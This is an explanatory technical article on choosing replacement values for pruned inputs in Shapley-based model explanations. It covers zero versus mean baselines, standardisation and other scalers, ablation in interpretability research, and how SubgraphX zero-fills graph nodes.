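# Replacing pruned inputs with zero when explaining a model, and when standardised features justify it

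## Why a removed input needs a substitute value, and why that value is often zero

A machine-learning model computes a prediction from a list of inputs. A credit model, for instance, might turn an applicant's income, debts and age into a risk score. Explanation methods estimate how much each input contributed to a given prediction, and this estimate is called the input's attribution. Many of these methods remove an input, run the model again and measure how much the prediction changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) calls them removal-based explanations and fits 26 existing methods into one framework, including SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used. The framework defines a method by three choices: how it removes inputs, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the measurements into a result for each input. The first choice usually involves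 a substitute value, often zero, because most models cannot run with an input missing.

### A model of three inputs cannot run on two

Take a credit model that computes its score as

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3) = 2 - 0.03\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2 - 0.01\,x_3$$

with income $x_1$ and debts $x_2$ in thousands, and age $x_3$ in years. An applicant aged 50 with an income of 40 and debts of 10 scores 0.8. To learn what the age contributed, one would like the score of the same applicant without an age, and there is no such score. The formula needs a number in the third place. Writing 0 there gives 1.3, so the age seems to have lowered the score by 0.5. Writing 40, which we may suppose is the average age of applicants, gives 0.9, and now the age seems to have lowered the score by only 0.1. Striking the last term out of the formula looks like a way around the choice, but it gives 1.3 again. It is the same operation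 as writing zero, and it compares the applicant with a newborn.

A few of the methods that Covert and colleagues surveyed instead train a separate model for every selection of inputs. With 20 inputs this takes more than a million models, and those trained on fewer inputs are different models from the one being explained. So in practice "removing" an input nearly always means choosing a value to replace it.

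A coalition, a term from game theory, is the set of inputs left in place during one query of the model. The inputs outside it are the pruned inputs. A baseline value is a fixed value that stands in for a pruned input. Zero-padding means replacing every pruned input with zero while leaving the size and structure of the data unchanged.

Covert and colleagues also require that the model return the same output for any two cases with the same values for the kept inputs, whatever their pruned inputs were. Zero-padding meets this requirement because it completely erases the pruned values. Blurring part of an image, which some methods use, does not, because the blurred patch still depends on the original pixels, and a large shape such as a mountain remains recognisable.

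### Sharing out the credit

The simplest attribution for an input is the change in output when that input is removed and all others stay the same. These attributions can add up to more than the output itself. For example, the model $f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1,x_2)$ outputs 1 for $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$. Replacing either input with zero lowers the output to 0, so each input gets an attribution of 1 and the two attributions sum to 2.

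The Shapley value avoids this double counting by looking at every coalition. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions*, introduce it with a company that has to divide its profit among its employees, knowing what profit each possible group of them would have made. For a model with a set $D$ of $d$ inputs, write $v(S)$ for the output when only the coalition $S$ is in place. The Shapley value of input $i$ is then

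$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The square bracket holds the marginal contribution of $i$, the change in output when $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is a weight. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes adding the inputs one at a time in a random order and recording the change in output when $i$ is added. The weight of $S$ is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are added before $i$.

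For the minimum model with a zero baseline, the four coalitions give

$$v(\varnothing)=\min(0,0)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=\min(1,0)=0,\quad v(\{2\})=\min(0,3)=0,\quad v(\{1,2\})=\min(1,3)=1.$$

With two inputs both weights equal ½, so

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,(0-0)+\tfrac12\,(1-0)=\tfrac12,$$

and the same sum gives $\phi_2=\tfrac12$. The attributions now add up to 1, which is the output for the real case minus the output with everything pruned. That always holds for Shapley values. The example comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, where it serves as a warning. Their own method, integrated gradients, accumulates the slope of the model along a straight line from the baseline to the real case, and it gives the whole unit to $x_1$. They thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

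### Three ways to fill the gap

The formula does not specify $v(S)$ when $S$ is missing some inputs. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) covers the usual options with a single expression. In it, $v(S)$ is the average of $f(x_S,X_{\bar S})$ over some distribution of replacements, where $x_S$ denotes the inputs that are kept and $X_{\bar S}$ the replacements for the pruned ones. The options differ only in that distribution.

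A fixed baseline puts all the weight on one chosen set of values $b$:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S}).$$

Marginal replacement draws the pruned inputs from the data without regard to the inputs that remain:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S}\sim p(X_{\bar S})}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Conditional replacement draws them only from values that are plausible given the inputs that remain:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S}\sim p(X_{\bar S}\mid x_S)}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

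A dataset of four rows, (0, 0), (4, 0), (1, 3) and (1, 5), shows how much this matters for the minimum model. The column averages are 1.5 and 2. The prediction to explain is again the one for (1, 3).

| Replacement | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fixed, average | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
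| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | −0.125 | 0.625 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The model and the case are the same in every row of the table, but the attribution of $x_1$ ranges from $+1/2$ to $-1/2$. All four values are calculated correctly. An $x_1$ of 1 is above zero but below average, so it raises the output relative to zero and lowers it relative to the average. This also happens outside toy models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a case in which integrated gradients with a zero baseline and with a mean baseline disagreed on the sign of most attributions, for one model and one input. It concludes that "the Shapley value" of a feature is underdetermined unless the researcher also reports the replacement rule, as the table shows.

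Averaging over data also has problems. The 1.25 in the marginal row comes mostly from the pair (4, 3), which combines values from two different rows and resembles nothing in the dataset. Conditional replacement excludes such pairs, but it requires knowing which values are plausible given the other inputs. These can be looked up in a four-row dataset, but with real data the conditional distribution is typically unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, and has to be approximated for each coalition. Conditional replacement can also give credit to an input that the model ignores if that input is correlated with one that the model uses.

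There is no agreed default. The paper on tabular foundation models treats conditional replacement as the standard. Chen and colleagues found that conditional and marginal replacement are by far the most common in practice. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) lists the fixed baseline among the three most common treatments of missing features today.

### Graphs

With graphs, an input is often a node, which has connections as well as numbers. A graph neural network (GNN) works on data such as molecules, where the atoms are nodes and the bonds are links between them. Each node $v$ starts with a vector of feature values $h_v^{(0)}$. In every layer the network computes a new vector for each node from the node's own vector and those of its neighbours $N(v)$, commonly in a form like

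$$h_v^{(k+1)}=\sigma\Bigl(W_1h_v^{(k)}+W_2\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(k)}+c\Bigr),$$

where training sets the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the constants $c$, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. After two layers a node's vector depends on its neighbours' neighbours as well. Deleting a node therefore does more than take away its own numbers: it shortens the sum at each neighbour and cuts every path that ran through the node. Writing zeros over the node's features leaves the graph as it was, and in the first layer a zeroed node adds nothing to its neighbours' sums. SubgraphX, a method that explains a GNN's prediction by picking out a connected part of the graph, treats pruned nodes in this way.

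### The case for zero

One reason to use a fixed baseline is that it needs only one run of the model per coalition, whereas the averaging rules need one run per coalition and replacement. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways to define the Shapley value and uses 100 background rows for the averaging rules. Ten inputs form 1,024 coalitions, so a full calculation with 100 rows takes 102,400 runs, compared with 1,024 for a fixed baseline. Sampling the coalitions reduces both numbers but keeps their ratio the same. This reason doesn't favour zero over other fixed values, since a baseline of 40 years needs as many runs as a baseline of zero.

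Zero does have a property that no other number shares. The first layer of a typical neural network computes, for each of its units $j$, a weighted sum

$$z_j=\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i+c_j .$$

Setting $x_i=0$ removes the input in a fairly literal sense, because the term $w_{ji}x_i$ vanishes for every unit, whatever the weights are, leaving the sum that the other inputs would have produced alone. For the same reason, people who interpret a linear model by multiplying each coefficient by its input are using a zero baseline, usually without having chosen one, as Chen and colleagues point out.

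However, the constant $c_j$ remains, and it was fitted with the missing term present. In the credit model above, training fitted the constant 2 using applicants who all had an age. If the average age is 40, dropping the age term raises the average score by 0.4, and that shift gives no information about any particular applicant. The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of model. A decision tree has no weighted terms for a zero to cancel. It compares an input with thresholds, and a zero falls on one side of each threshold like any other number.

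Another argument for zero is that an all-zero input can produce an output of zero. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) considered a network in which every layer takes weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function to them. If all the additive constants (the "biases") are zero and the nonlinear function maps zero to zero, as ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent do, then an all-zero input produces zeros at every layer, including the output for every class. This does not hold for the sigmoid function, which maps zero to one half. Ancona and colleagues added that in practice the output is often near zero even in networks with non-zero biases.

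Attributions are easier to read when the baseline output is near zero. They add up to the real output minus the baseline output, so in that case they add up to roughly the prediction itself. For this reason, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended that developers check that their baseline has a near-zero score. This argument has two weaknesses. An output of zero need not be neutral, since for a model that predicts house prices it means the house is worth nothing. The argument also applies only to the all-zero input, while nearly all the coalitions in a Shapley calculation mix zeros with real values. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that some of these mixtures are very unlike anything in the training data and might distort the attributions.

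Precedent is another reason for using zero. Covert and colleagues list three methods that remove inputs by setting them to zero: Occlusion, which slides a patch across an image and measures how the prediction changes, and the later RISE and CXPlain. In 2017, Ancona and colleagues called zero the canonical choice and cited several earlier papers for it. For language models, *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) describes "padding" the missing features, typically with a zero-valued embedding (the vector that represents a word inside the model) or the special token that pads short texts to full length.

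The precedents all use zero, but it doesn't always represent the same thing. Sundararajan and colleagues took a black image as the natural baseline for object recognition. Ancona and colleagues described the original occluding patch as grey, and in their own tests on handwritten digits they rescaled the images so that the background was −1 and the pen stroke 1. Zero was then a mid-grey, and blank background differed from the baseline as much as a stroke did. What zero represents depends on how the data were scaled, so a method that adopts zero without the same scaling gets little support from these precedents.

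### "Reasonable, although arbitrary"

After making the case for zero based on the network's output, Ancona and colleagues called the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary". They also identified a problem with any fixed baseline. The baseline value has to be a number that the model accepts, but that number may also occur as a real measurement. Nothing in the input then shows whether the feature is missing or actually has that value.

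If the real value of input $i$ is zero and the baseline is also zero, "removing" $i$ changes nothing in any coalition. Every marginal contribution is then zero, and so is the Shapley value, no matter how strongly the model relies on the input. An attribution can therefore depend on how an input is coded, even when the coding makes no difference to the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues give an example with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. When men are coded as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of zero. If men are coded as 1 instead, and the model is adjusted so that all its predictions stay the same, the attribution is −10.

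In other data, zero is a physical state, and not always a neutral one. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) applies Shapley values to neural networks that imitate physical simulations. In the model of heat, a region set to zero has no heat. In the model of fluid seeping through a porous material, the input is the permeability of each cell, so a cell set to zero blocks the flow. "Removing" a cell this way therefore measures the effect of putting an obstacle there. The paper recommends choosing the baseline case by case and reporting it along with the attributions.

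According to Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and their study offers some evidence of what happens when zero is used as one. They showed explanations of risk predictions to 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, and collected 3,735 case reviews. When an explanation used a zero baseline, the odds that a reviewer called it clear were 0.57 times the study average. With a mean baseline, the odds were 1.17 times the average, a difference that could be due to chance. The study does not establish why zero did so badly, but its numerical features were largely left uncentred, so zero meant a literal zero rather than the mean. If the features had been standardised, the two baselines would have been the same.

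## Scaling the features so that zero means average

Standardisation replaces each feature value with its distance from the training average, measured in standard deviations:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean of feature $i$ over the training data and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation. People usually do this to help training. A feature with a far larger variance than the others can drown them out, as scikit-learn's *Preprocessing data*, the scaling guide of a widely used Python library, warns. The effect on explanations is a by-product. Turning the formula round gives $x_i=\mu_i+\sigma_i z_i$, so a zero in the scaled data always stands for the training mean.

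Let $g$ be the model that receives the scaled features, and let $f$ be the whole pipeline, which takes raw features, scales them and runs $g$. Then for every coalition $S$

$$g(z_S,\,0_{\bar S})=f(x_S,\,\mu_{\bar S}).$$

Both sides describe the same run of the same model, so the marginal contributions and Shapley values are also the same. This holds for neural networks and decision trees as well as linear formulas, because it depends only on the numbers that reach the model. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) describes a vector of zeros as the standard baseline and notes that it coincides with the average vector when the features are standardised. Subtracting the mean puts the average at zero, and dividing by $\sigma_i$ then changes the unit without moving zero.

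Zero-padding after standardisation is therefore the same as filling with the mean. Whether the mean is a good substitute for a missing value depends on the model, and the result can be anything from exactly right to wrong in sign.

### A newborn and an average adult

Suppose a model predicts $f = 5 + 0.2\times\text{age}$, and the ages in its training data have a mean of 40 years and a standard deviation of 10. For a person aged 50, it predicts 15. Replacing the age with a raw zero gives 5, so age gets credit for 10 of the 15 points. This correctly compares the person with a newborn, but people rarely want that comparison.

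If $z$ is the standardised age, then the age is $40+10z$, the model becomes $13+2z$, and the person has $z=1$. Replacing $z$ with zero now gives 13, which is the prediction for someone of average age. The person's own prediction is 15, so age gets credit for 2 points.

The sign of the attribution also becomes useful. With a raw zero, people aged 30, 40 and 50 get age attributions of 6, 8 and 10, and no adult can get a negative one. With a scaled zero, the same three people get −2, 0 and 2.

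The constant has gone up from 5 to 13, the average prediction over the training data. Centring also removes the shift in the average score caused by cancelling the age term in the credit model. A standardised feature averages zero over the training data, and so does its term $w_iz_i$. Dropping the term therefore doesn't change the average of the sum. The same is true of the weighted sums in the first layer of a neural network, but not of those in later layers, because a nonlinear function comes in between.

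With a fixed baseline, an input that equals the baseline gets an attribution of zero, even if the model uses that feature. Standardisation only changes which inputs this affects. If the average age is 40, a 40-year-old now gets an age attribution of zero. Chen and colleagues point out that in images, a mean baseline biases regions that resemble the mean towards low importance. A reader can take the zero to mean that this person's age makes no difference compared with an average age, but not that the model ignores age.

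### Recoding a feature changes nothing

In Chen and colleagues' height, weight and gender example, recoding moved a man's gender attribution from 0 to −10. They then repeated the example with a mean baseline. The man has average height and weight, so both get an attribution of zero, and his gender attribution is the same under either coding.

Half of the people in the example are men, so the mean of the gender feature is 0.5 whether men are coded as 1 or 0. If men are 1, the coefficient is −10 and the attribution for a man is $-10\times(1-0.5)=-5$. If men are 0, the coefficient must be +10 to keep the predictions the same, and the attribution is $10\times(0-0.5)=-5$.

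For any model, using the mean as the baseline gives an equivalent input when a feature is shifted or stretched. If $x'=ax+b$, the mean becomes $a\mu+b$, which is the old mean in the new coding. For example, an average of 15 °C becomes 59 °F, which is the same temperature, whereas 0 °C and 0 °F are different temperatures. Taking a logarithm does move the baseline, because it is neither a shift nor a stretch.

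However, a consistent value is not necessarily meaningful. Chen and colleagues remark that the average gender, half male and half female, never occurs in the data. *Competition analysis on the over-the-counter credit default swap market* (2020) has an even clearer example, a balanced feature that takes the values −1 and +1. Its mean is already zero, but the feature never takes that value.

### For a linear model the scaled zero is exact

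For a linear model, one run with zeros gives the same answer as marginal replacement. Let $f(x)=b+\sum_i w_ix_i$. Then

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[b+\sum_{i\in S}w_ix_i+\sum_{i\notin S}w_iX_i\Bigr]=b+\sum_{i\in S}w_ix_i+\sum_{i\notin S}w_i\mu_i=f(x_S,\mu_{\bar S}).$$

The middle step uses only the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which is true of correlated features as well. When input $i$ joins a coalition, $w_i\mu_i$ turns into $w_ix_i$, and the output changes by the same amount whatever else is in place. The Shapley weights add up to 1, so

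$$\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\mu_i)=w_i\sigma_iz_i .$$

For the 50-year-old this is $0.2\times10\times1=2$, as before. The faster calculation is just as accurate, provided that the model is linear and the background sample has the same mean as the training data.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derive mean filling from conditional replacement in two steps. If the features are independent, conditional replacement becomes marginal replacement. If the model is also linear, marginal replacement gives the same result as running the model once with the replaced features set to their means. They give the same formula for $\phi_i$, and they give the part of the prediction that belongs to no feature as $b$. For the attributions to add up to the prediction, this constant must be $b+\sum_iw_i\mu_i$, which equals $b$ only if the means contribute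 nothing to the prediction, as with standardised features.

The first assumption is harder to satisfy than the second. Suppose a model outputs $z_1$ and ignores $z_2$, and the two inputs are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. If $z_2=1$ and $z_1$ is pruned, the expected value of $z_1$ under conditional replacement is 0.8, so $z_2$ gets an attribution of 0.4 because it is informative about $z_1$. With zero-padding, $z_2$ gets an attribution of zero. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, includes the independence assumption only for reference and advises against it, because it often produces incorrect conditional values on real data. This objection holds if conditional values are the goal, but someone who wants to know which inputs the formula uses will prefer the zero for $z_2$.

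### Two correlated inputs multiplied together

The proof fails once inputs interact. Let $f=z_1z_2$, with both inputs standardised and a correlation of $\rho$ between them. Zero-padding gives an output of 0 for every coalition except the full one, since a product with a zero in it is zero. Each input therefore gets half of the prediction:

$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12\,z_1z_2 .$$

Under marginal replacement, the coalitions of one input still give 0, because the other input averages zero. With everything pruned the result is different. The average of $z_1z_2$ over the data is $\rho$, which is what correlation means for standardised variables. So

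$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0-\rho)+\tfrac12(z_1z_2-0)=\tfrac12(z_1z_2-\rho),$$

and the same for $\phi_2$. The two answers differ by $\rho/2$ for each input, however many cases one looks at.

When the correlation is 0.8, $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0.5$, the prediction is 0.5. The table also includes conditional replacement, calculated for a joint normal distribution.

| Replacement | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
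|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.45 |

The average prediction over the population is 0.8, so this case scores below average. Zero-padding still shows both inputs raising the score because it starts from the prediction for a case with average inputs, which is 0, rather than from the average prediction.

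The two formulas differ in this model only because the inputs both interact and are correlated. They agree if $\rho=0$, and in a linear model correlation does not make them differ, however strong it is. A curved response such as $z_1^2$ makes them differ even with a single input.

Izzo and colleagues tested baselines for a nonlinear model on 100 synthetic datasets, each with five independent features of mean 0 and variance 1 and a nonlinear boundary between two classes. To score a baseline, they took the features that its attributions ranked highest, replaced them with their averages, retrained the network and measured the loss in performance. Averaging over baselines drawn from the data did best, followed by zero and a baseline of their own design. This is moderately encouraging for zero, but the score depends only on how the features are ranked, so a baseline could do well even if its attributions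 had the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

### Putting the zeros in the right place

All of this assumes that a zero reaching the model really does stand for the training mean. In practice several things can go wrong.

The mean and standard deviation have to come from the training set and stay fixed afterwards. The standard scaler in scikit-learn stores both numbers and reapplies them to new data. Suppose someone explains predictions for a group of pensioners with an average age of 70 and fits a new scaler to that group. A 70-year-old now has $z=0$, which stands for an age of 40 in the training data. The model then predicts 13 instead of 19, so the explanation is wrong too. Refitting the scaler to the single case being explained is even worse. The mean of one row is the row itself, so every feature becomes zero, pruning changes nothing, and every attribution is zero.

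The zeros also have to go in after the scaling. A raw zero for age becomes $(0-40)/10=-4$ once scaled, which again represents a newborn instead of someone of average age. This mistake is easy to make when an explanation tool receives the whole pipeline, including the scaler, and the user asks for a zero baseline. The right baseline is then the vector of raw training means. A quick check is to print the model's inputs for a fully pruned case and see whether they are all zero.

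What happened before the scaling matters too. If a fifth of the ages were missing and somebody stored them as 0, the mean that the scaler learns is 32 and not 40. Features computed from other features cause a subtler problem. Imagine a model that receives both age and age squared, each standardised. The average of the squares is $40^2+10^2=1{,}700$, so a pruned person is 40 years old with a squared age that belongs to someone of 41.2. No real case has this combination, however carefully one did the scaling. (A constant feature has a standard deviation of zero, and scikit-learn doesn't divide it by anything.)

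Golgoon, Franks and colleagues (2024) state this convention explicitly for graphs in *MBExplainer*, a method for explaining pipelines in which a graph neural network condenses a graph into a few numbers and a second model combines these with ordinary tabular features. The method prunes a node by setting all its features to zero, and prunes a node feature by setting it to zero in every node. Golgoon and colleagues call it crucial that zero be a sensible way to neutralise a feature, and they use standard scaling to give every node feature a mean of zero. They prune a tabular feature by writing in its average value directly, so pruning replaces both kinds of feature with their average.

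In the test on 188 molecules, the mean and standard deviation of the node features came from the 169 training molecules, while the tabular averages came from the entire dataset. If that description is taken literally, the tabular averages include the 19 molecules held out from training. The effect is probably small here, but an explanation can easily end up mixing two kinds of "average" in this way.

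### The average of what?

Which population supplies the mean is a more serious choice than it looks, above all when a dataset mixes different kinds of things.

In a payment network of 90 customers with a monthly turnover of 2 (in thousands) each and 10 merchants with a turnover of 50 each, the mean over all nodes is 6.8. Replacing a merchant's scaled turnover with zero therefore gives it a turnover of 6.8, far from that of any merchant in the data. If customers and merchants were scaled separately, zero would stand for the average member of each group. This has to be done before training, because the model learns from the scaled values. For a model that is already trained, one can keep the scaler and replace the merchant's turnover with the scaled value of the merchants' mean, which is not zero.

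Sensors raise the same issue. Suppose a mountain station usually reads 5 °C and a valley station 15 °C, and the mountain station reads 6 °C today. If each sensor has its own scaler, zero means that sensor's usual reading, and the attribution measures the effect of being one degree warmer than usual. If both share a scaler, zero means 10 °C, and the attribution measures the effect of being four degrees colder than that, a difference that mostly reflects the station's location. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a reader who sees only the final number cannot tell which was made. Chen and colleagues make the same point about people. With baselines drawn from older men, attributions explain why one older man's risk differs from that of other older men.

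For graphs, the average can be taken over nodes or over graphs, and the two can differ. If a molecule of 30 atoms has 24 carbons and a molecule of 10 atoms has 4, carbon makes up 70% of all atoms, but the average molecule is 60% carbon. A scaler fitted to the table of nodes uses the 70% figure, in which large graphs count for more.

### Other scalers put zero elsewhere

We can't conclude that zero is the mean just because the features were scaled. Suppose the training data has five bank balances of 1, 2, 2, 8 and 32 thousand, and the pipeline adds 0.1 to a score for every thousand in the account, whichever scaler it contains. The last column gives the attribution for a customer with a balance of 8 thousand.

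| Scaling | A zero stands for | Balance | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or division without centring | Raw zero | 0 | 0.80 |
| Min–max, to the range 0 to 1 | Training minimum | 1 | 0.70 |
| Median-based | Training median | 2 | 0.60 |
| Logarithm, then standardisation | Geometric mean | 4 | 0.40 |
| Standardisation | Mean | 9 | −0.10 |
| Min–max, to the range −1 to 1 | Midpoint of the range | 16.5 | −0.85 |

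Min–max scaling computes $(x-\min)/(\max-\min)$, so zero represents the feature's smallest value in the training set. That may be a natural reference for a count but an odd one for blood pressure. New values can also scale to below zero. In an example in the scikit-learn guide, a column runs from 0 to 2 in training, and a new value of −3 becomes −1.5. Scaling to the range −1 to 1 instead puts zero halfway between the training minimum and maximum, and a single outlier can shift that midpoint a long way.

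Median-based scaling subtracts the median and divides by a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect, usually the range of the middle half of the data. Without the customer who has 32 thousand, the mean balance would fall from 9 thousand to 3.25 thousand, but the median would still be 2 thousand. The linear-model proof no longer applies with this scaling because it relies on the mean. With a median baseline, a linear model's attributions explain how far a prediction is from the prediction for a typical case, not from the average prediction.

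Scaling without centring is common for sparse data, or tables made up mostly of zeros, such as word counts. Subtracting the mean would turn nearly every zero into a nonzero value and could exhaust the computer's memory, so scikit-learn's `StandardScaler` raises an error on sparse input unless the user switches centring off. A zero in data scaled with `StandardScaler` can therefore still be a raw zero rather than the feature's average. For word counts this is often useful, since a zero means that the word is absent.

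If a feature is logged and then standardised, a zero stands for the average of the logs, which corresponds to the geometric mean of the raw values, here 4. If it is logged but not standardised, a zero stands for a raw value of 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. That baseline is a thousand euros if the data are in thousands of euros and one euro if they are in euros. Using $\log(1+x)$ avoids this dependence on units because it maps a raw zero to zero.

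Whether the geometric or the ordinary mean is the better choice depends on the scale on which the model is linear, or nearly so. If the model is linear in the logarithm of the balance, the proof holds with logs in place of raw values, and the geometric mean gives exactly the marginal-replacement answer.

### Inside the network, nobody has centred the zeros

Researchers who study how neural networks work internally also have to choose a replacement value. In an ablation, they overwrite an activation, one of the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, and see what changes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) lists the usual options. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero, mean ablation with its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation with its value on another, randomly chosen input.

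Standardising a network's inputs does not centre its activations. If a unit's weighted sum follows a standard normal distribution, its output after ReLU averages about 0.4. A zero there means that the unit is off, not that its output is average.

Some activations are centred near zero without any scaling. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) examined attention neurons, which are in the layers that carry information between words or image patches. The values of these neurons do not pass through a function like ReLU, which would push them to one side. Most were spread roughly symmetrically around zero, though a minority were centred elsewhere. They ablated randomly chosen neurons in steps of 10% in three language models and one image model. With half the neurons ablated, the next-word accuracy of the language model Mistral 7B fell from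 60.1% to 49.7% under mean ablation and to 48.0% under zero ablation. In the image model, accuracy fell to 48.7% under both methods, and the small differences between them were not statistically significant. In RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, mean ablation did better at 50% and zero ablation did slightly better at 90%.

Random selection favours this kind of agreement, because most of the chosen neurons come from the well-centred majority. Attributing a behaviour to one particular component is a harder test. Li and Janson ablated whole attention heads (groups of attention neurons that work together) and other blocks in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to work out who received something. For example, Mary and John go to the store, and the model has to work out to whom Mary gives the apple. Their reference method replaced a component's value with its value from the same sentence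 with different names. The ranking of components by importance had a correlation of 0.825 with the reference under mean ablation and only 0.590 under zero ablation. Li and Janson acknowledge that the reference is imperfect, since the altered sentence can still contain useful information about the original.

The difference probably arises because later parts of the network work less well when they receive a zero they never encountered in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that all components of a large language model read from and write to a shared stream of numbers, so zeroing even an irrelevant head can disturb a relevant one later in the network. Replacing the head's output with its mean at least preserves what the head normally writes there. In that paper's experiments, zero ablation required keeping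 more components than mean ablation did to maintain good performance.

The starkest disagreement between zeroing and mean ablation comes from an experiment run on a home computer and posted to an online forum in 2026. It tested which attention head in layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B drives an internal signal that responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. Zeroing head 3 cut the signal by 57%, compared with 12% for head 6, and a draft write-up named head 3 as the source. Replacing head 3's output with its mean then raised the signal by 7%, and none of the heads reported lowered it under mean ablation.

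This is one signal in one layer of one model, measured on 2,000 artificial word sequences. The author reports that the qualitative result held across three training runs of the tool that extracts such signals, but warns against relying on the effect sizes and did not try resample ablation. The mean-ablation result does not prove that head 3 is irrelevant, since other heads may have compensated for it. The author cites Li and Janson for a three- to tenfold disagreement among the common methods, but their ratios compare each method with the best possible constant, not with the other methods. Zero and mean ablation agreed on a second signal, related to repeated phrasing, which fell by about 30% under either method when the author ablated head 6.

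## Filling pruned graph nodes with zeros, and what those nodes still do

A zero-filled node in a graph keeps its links. The first layer of the network computes a new vector for it from its neighbours' values, so after that layer the node is usually no longer zero. It still counts in its neighbours' averages, passes on messages, and contributes to the final summary of the graph. How much this matters depends on the network's architecture, and standardising the features removes only part of the effect.

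### How SubgraphX chooses a subgraph

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which returns one connected piece of the graph as its explanation, such as a ring of atoms in a molecule. There are far too many possible pieces to try them all, so the method uses a search to propose pieces and a score to rate them.

The search starts from the whole graph and works towards smaller ones. Each step removes one node together with all its links. If the rest falls apart, the search keeps only the largest part. In the experiments it considered up to 12 nodes for removal at each step, usually those with the fewest links, and it stopped once the subgraph was small enough. It then started again from the top, 20 times in all. At each step it chose the removal $a$ with the highest value of

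$$Q(a)+\lambda\,R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1+C(a)},$$

where $R(a)$ is the score of the subgraph that the removal leaves, $Q(a)$ is the average score of the final subgraphs that earlier passes reached through it, and $C(a)$ is the number of those passes. The second term shrinks as $C(a)$ grows, so the search tries neglected removals before it settles on the ones that have done well. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance.

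The score is a Shapley value in which the whole candidate subgraph counts as one player. The other players are the nodes within $L$ links of it, where $L$ is the number of layers, because information travels only one link per layer. SubgraphX draws 100 random coalitions of these players and runs the model twice for each, first keeping the features of the candidate subgraph and the coalition, then keeping only the coalition's. In each run, it sets every other node's features to zero. The score is the average difference in predicted probability between the two runs.

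SubgraphX prunes nodes in two senses. Its search deletes nodes and links to decide which candidate to look at next, but to score a candidate it runs the model on a graph with all the original nodes and links, setting some nodes' features to zero. The model therefore never receives the small connected fragment that the user finally sees. As published, the algorithm sets the features of nodes more than $L$ links from the candidate to zero in every run.

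Yuan and colleagues say they do not delete the nodes during scoring because graphs are very sensitive to structural changes. They cite earlier work for this but do not test it. The claim is plausible for molecules, since deleting one carbon atom opens a ring and changes the number of bonds at its neighbours. However, a ring with a blank atom is not a molecule either, so zero-padding avoids an unfamiliar structure but introduces unfamiliar features.

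When the model makes a prediction about a single node, such as the topic of one article in a citation network, that target node is exempt and keeps its features in every run. When the model predicts a link between two nodes, both keep their features. The exemption is needed because blanking the target would change the question to one about a different node. However, the target's own features never get any credit, because they are present even in the empty coalition and their effect is therefore part of the baseline output.

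Yuan and colleagues do not require standardised features for zero-filling in SubgraphX, whereas MBExplainer requires centred node features. In DIG, the code library in which they published SubgraphX, zero-filling is the default for scoring, and `split` is the alternative. The library's drawing functions show that in the molecule dataset MUTAG, an atom's features are all zeros except for a single 1 that marks its element, so a zero-filled atom has no element. For BBBP, another molecule dataset, the functions read the first feature as the atomic number, and no element has the atomic number 0.

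### Three nodes, one of them pruned

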